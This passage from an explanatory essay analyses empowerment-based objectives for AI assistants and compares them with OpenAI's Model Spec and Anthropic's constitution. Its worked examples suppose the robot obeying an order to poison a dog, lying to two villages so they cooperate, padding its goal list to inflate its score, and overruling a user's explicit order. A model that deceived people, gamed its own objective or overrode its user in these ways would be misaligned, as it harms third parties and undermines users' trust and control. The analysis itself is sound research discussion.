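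Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people. They intend this to discourage the robot from making people depend on it. The assumption should also make stopping the robot look like less of a loss.

### Harmful goals and the choice of what to count

The results on menus, confirmations, commitments and buttons have proofs, but only for very simple situations. Heitzig and Potham make several other predictions without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others than the means of self-harm.

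This last prediction offers limited protection against misuse, because harmful goals are counted too. Suppose a user and a neighbour can each reach 100 goals, one of the user's goals is to poison the neighbour's dog, and the dog's death would prevent the neighbour from reaching ten of theirs. A robot that treats all the user's goals as equally likely assigns a 1% chance to the user ordering the poisoning.

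If the robot promises to obey, the sum inside the user's formula rises from 99 to 100. The neighbour's ten goals become 99% reliable instead of certain, so the neighbour's sum falls only from 100 to 99.8. With ξ at 1 and no weight on later steps, the robot makes the promise. It would refuse only if the dog's death put more than about half of the neighbour's goals out of reach.

A robot that made no promise and decided only after hearing the order would refuse, because the neighbour's loss would then be certain. A robot that gave weight to later steps would also take the neighbour's lasting loss more seriously. But a robot bound by a promise to obey orders in general would follow an order about poison as reliably as an order about tea.

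The robot could also raise people's power by deceiving them. For example, two villages might each be willing to save water only if they expect the other to do the same, so the robot might tell each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham list such manipulation as a possible effect and suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave.

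Someone also has to decide which goals to count. If a list has 50 kinds of tea and one kind of coffee, a robot that can stock either drink scores 5.64 bits for tea and 0 for coffee. A robot that could influence the list might add thousands of trivial goals that people can already reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal attainment can manipulate the choice of goals in this way, and say that a companion manuscript examines the problem and proposes a fix.

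Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the choice by counting every possible state, or every possible course of events, as a goal. But this brings back a problem with capacity. In the building with four rooms and seven useless switches, the switches allow far more courses of events than the doors do, so the robot would enable the switches again. The list of goals excludes useless influence only if the goals on it reflect what people might care about.

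### Inferring what the person wants

An assistant could instead learn which goals a person has, as in an assistance game. Heitzig and Potham describe an intermediate approach, in which the robot still considers many goals but weights each by how likely the person is to have it. It updates these weights as it observes the person. How quickly it learns and forgets determines whether it behaves more like an empowering robot or more like an assistant that pursues one inferred goal.

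Inferring intent helps most with careless orders such as "fill the bath". Counting goals equally gives a flooded floor the same weight as a warm bath, but an assistant that knows almost nobody wants a flood can give that result almost no weight. Milli and colleagues showed that inference can also correct slips.

The drawback is that the assistant may stop serving goals it considers unlikely. Suppose it can provide tea with certainty, or any of four drinks with 80% reliability. With equal weights and z at 2, it offers all four. Once it is more than 64% sure that the person wants tea, it offers only tea. Someone who wants coffee that day then has no chance of getting it, instead of an 80% chance.

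Inference can also lead the assistant to overrule a clear order. Suppose the person names the wrong drink one time in ten, chosen at random from the other three. If the assistant already thought coffee more than 27 times as likely as tea, it should bring coffee even after hearing "tea". With a prior of 97% for coffee and 1% for each other drink, it would conclude that the person probably misspoke. A designer could prevent this by making the assistant forget fast enough that the odds never reach 27 to 1, but the assistant would then correct fewer real slips.

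Empowerment was supposed to avoid this guesswork. Goal-attainment power already needs some of it, because it relies on a model of what people do when they pursue each goal. Weighting goals also requires estimating how common each one is and telling apart goals that lead to the same behaviour. Someone who always orders tea may like tea, dislike coffee or want the biscuit that comes with it. If the café stops serving biscuits, what they want will depend on the reason, which the assistant can't tell from their past orders.

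Better inference of intent can make misuse worse. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants to poison the dog and gives that goal 90% of the weight. Refusing would then reduce the user's power from 6.64 bits to 3.32, while obeying would reduce the neighbour's by only about 0.15 bits. The assistant therefore obeys, even if it waits for the order before deciding. If it were equally sure that the neighbour wanted the dog alive, and weighted the neighbour's goals in the same way, the two losses would be equal and the formula would not favour either choice.

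Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit instead of an objective. The robot would help its user with whatever they seem to want, as in an assistance game, but would reject actions it expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This limit could block many harmful orders, but also a user's request to give away their savings. Heitzig and Potham note that sometimes no available action might satisfy such a limit.

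### Written rules for interpreting and refusing orders

AI companies mostly rely on written guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both are examples of written intent filters, but neither includes an instruction to maximise capacity, so they do not show that such a filter would work on a capacity maximiser.

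OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation is faithfulness to intent, which requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally.

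*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the new text that rejects two extremes. A model that "follows instructions only literally" fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, for example, it may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

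The Model Spec applies this to several kinds of unclear instructions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means. Customer service says only bereaved travellers qualify for a waiver. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should admit to the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay.

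In another example, the user tells the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check once, then order the cake if the user confirms. If the user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without checking. At an error rate of 10%, Heitzig and Potham's robot would also ask for confirmation once, but nothing in its formula would distinguish the cake from the cupcakes, because that distinction depends on the purpose of the original instruction.

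The model can also infer details that the user leaves out. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a preference that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it. The user can correct this inference more easily than a hidden weight on a goal.

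OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the risk that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. As thezvi points out, the control of side effects used to be a root-level rule, which users cannot change. In the 2026 version, OpenAI made it a user-level principle, so a user who explicitly overrides it can get something closer to literal obedience.

Preventing misuse requires rules that apply even when the user's intention is clear. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI says that models should follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule takes priority, no matter how many goals the bomb would help the user reach.

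Anthropic's approach relies more on character and judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". It discusses how Claude should weigh helpfulness against other values and how it should treat Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret the company's guidelines according to their purpose, which is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. The constitution also includes some absolute limits, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

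A designer could impose similar rules on a capacity maximiser by letting it choose only among permitted behaviours, even if this reduced its capacity. But the assistant would still exploit whatever the rules allowed. Under a rule against heating a room above 22 degrees, it could use 20 degrees for one phrase and 21 for the other, and still score 3 bits for the eight wordings. A rule to follow the purpose of each order would prevent this, but only if the assistant could recognise the purpose, which again requires inference.

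Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. OpenAI measures compliance by having a language model grade responses. Its staff check the grading criteria against human judgements, because both the criteria and the grader can be wrong.

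The rules can be unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between principles in such documents. They found thousands of cases in which the principles contradicted each other or allowed more than one interpretation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed in which values they tended to put first.
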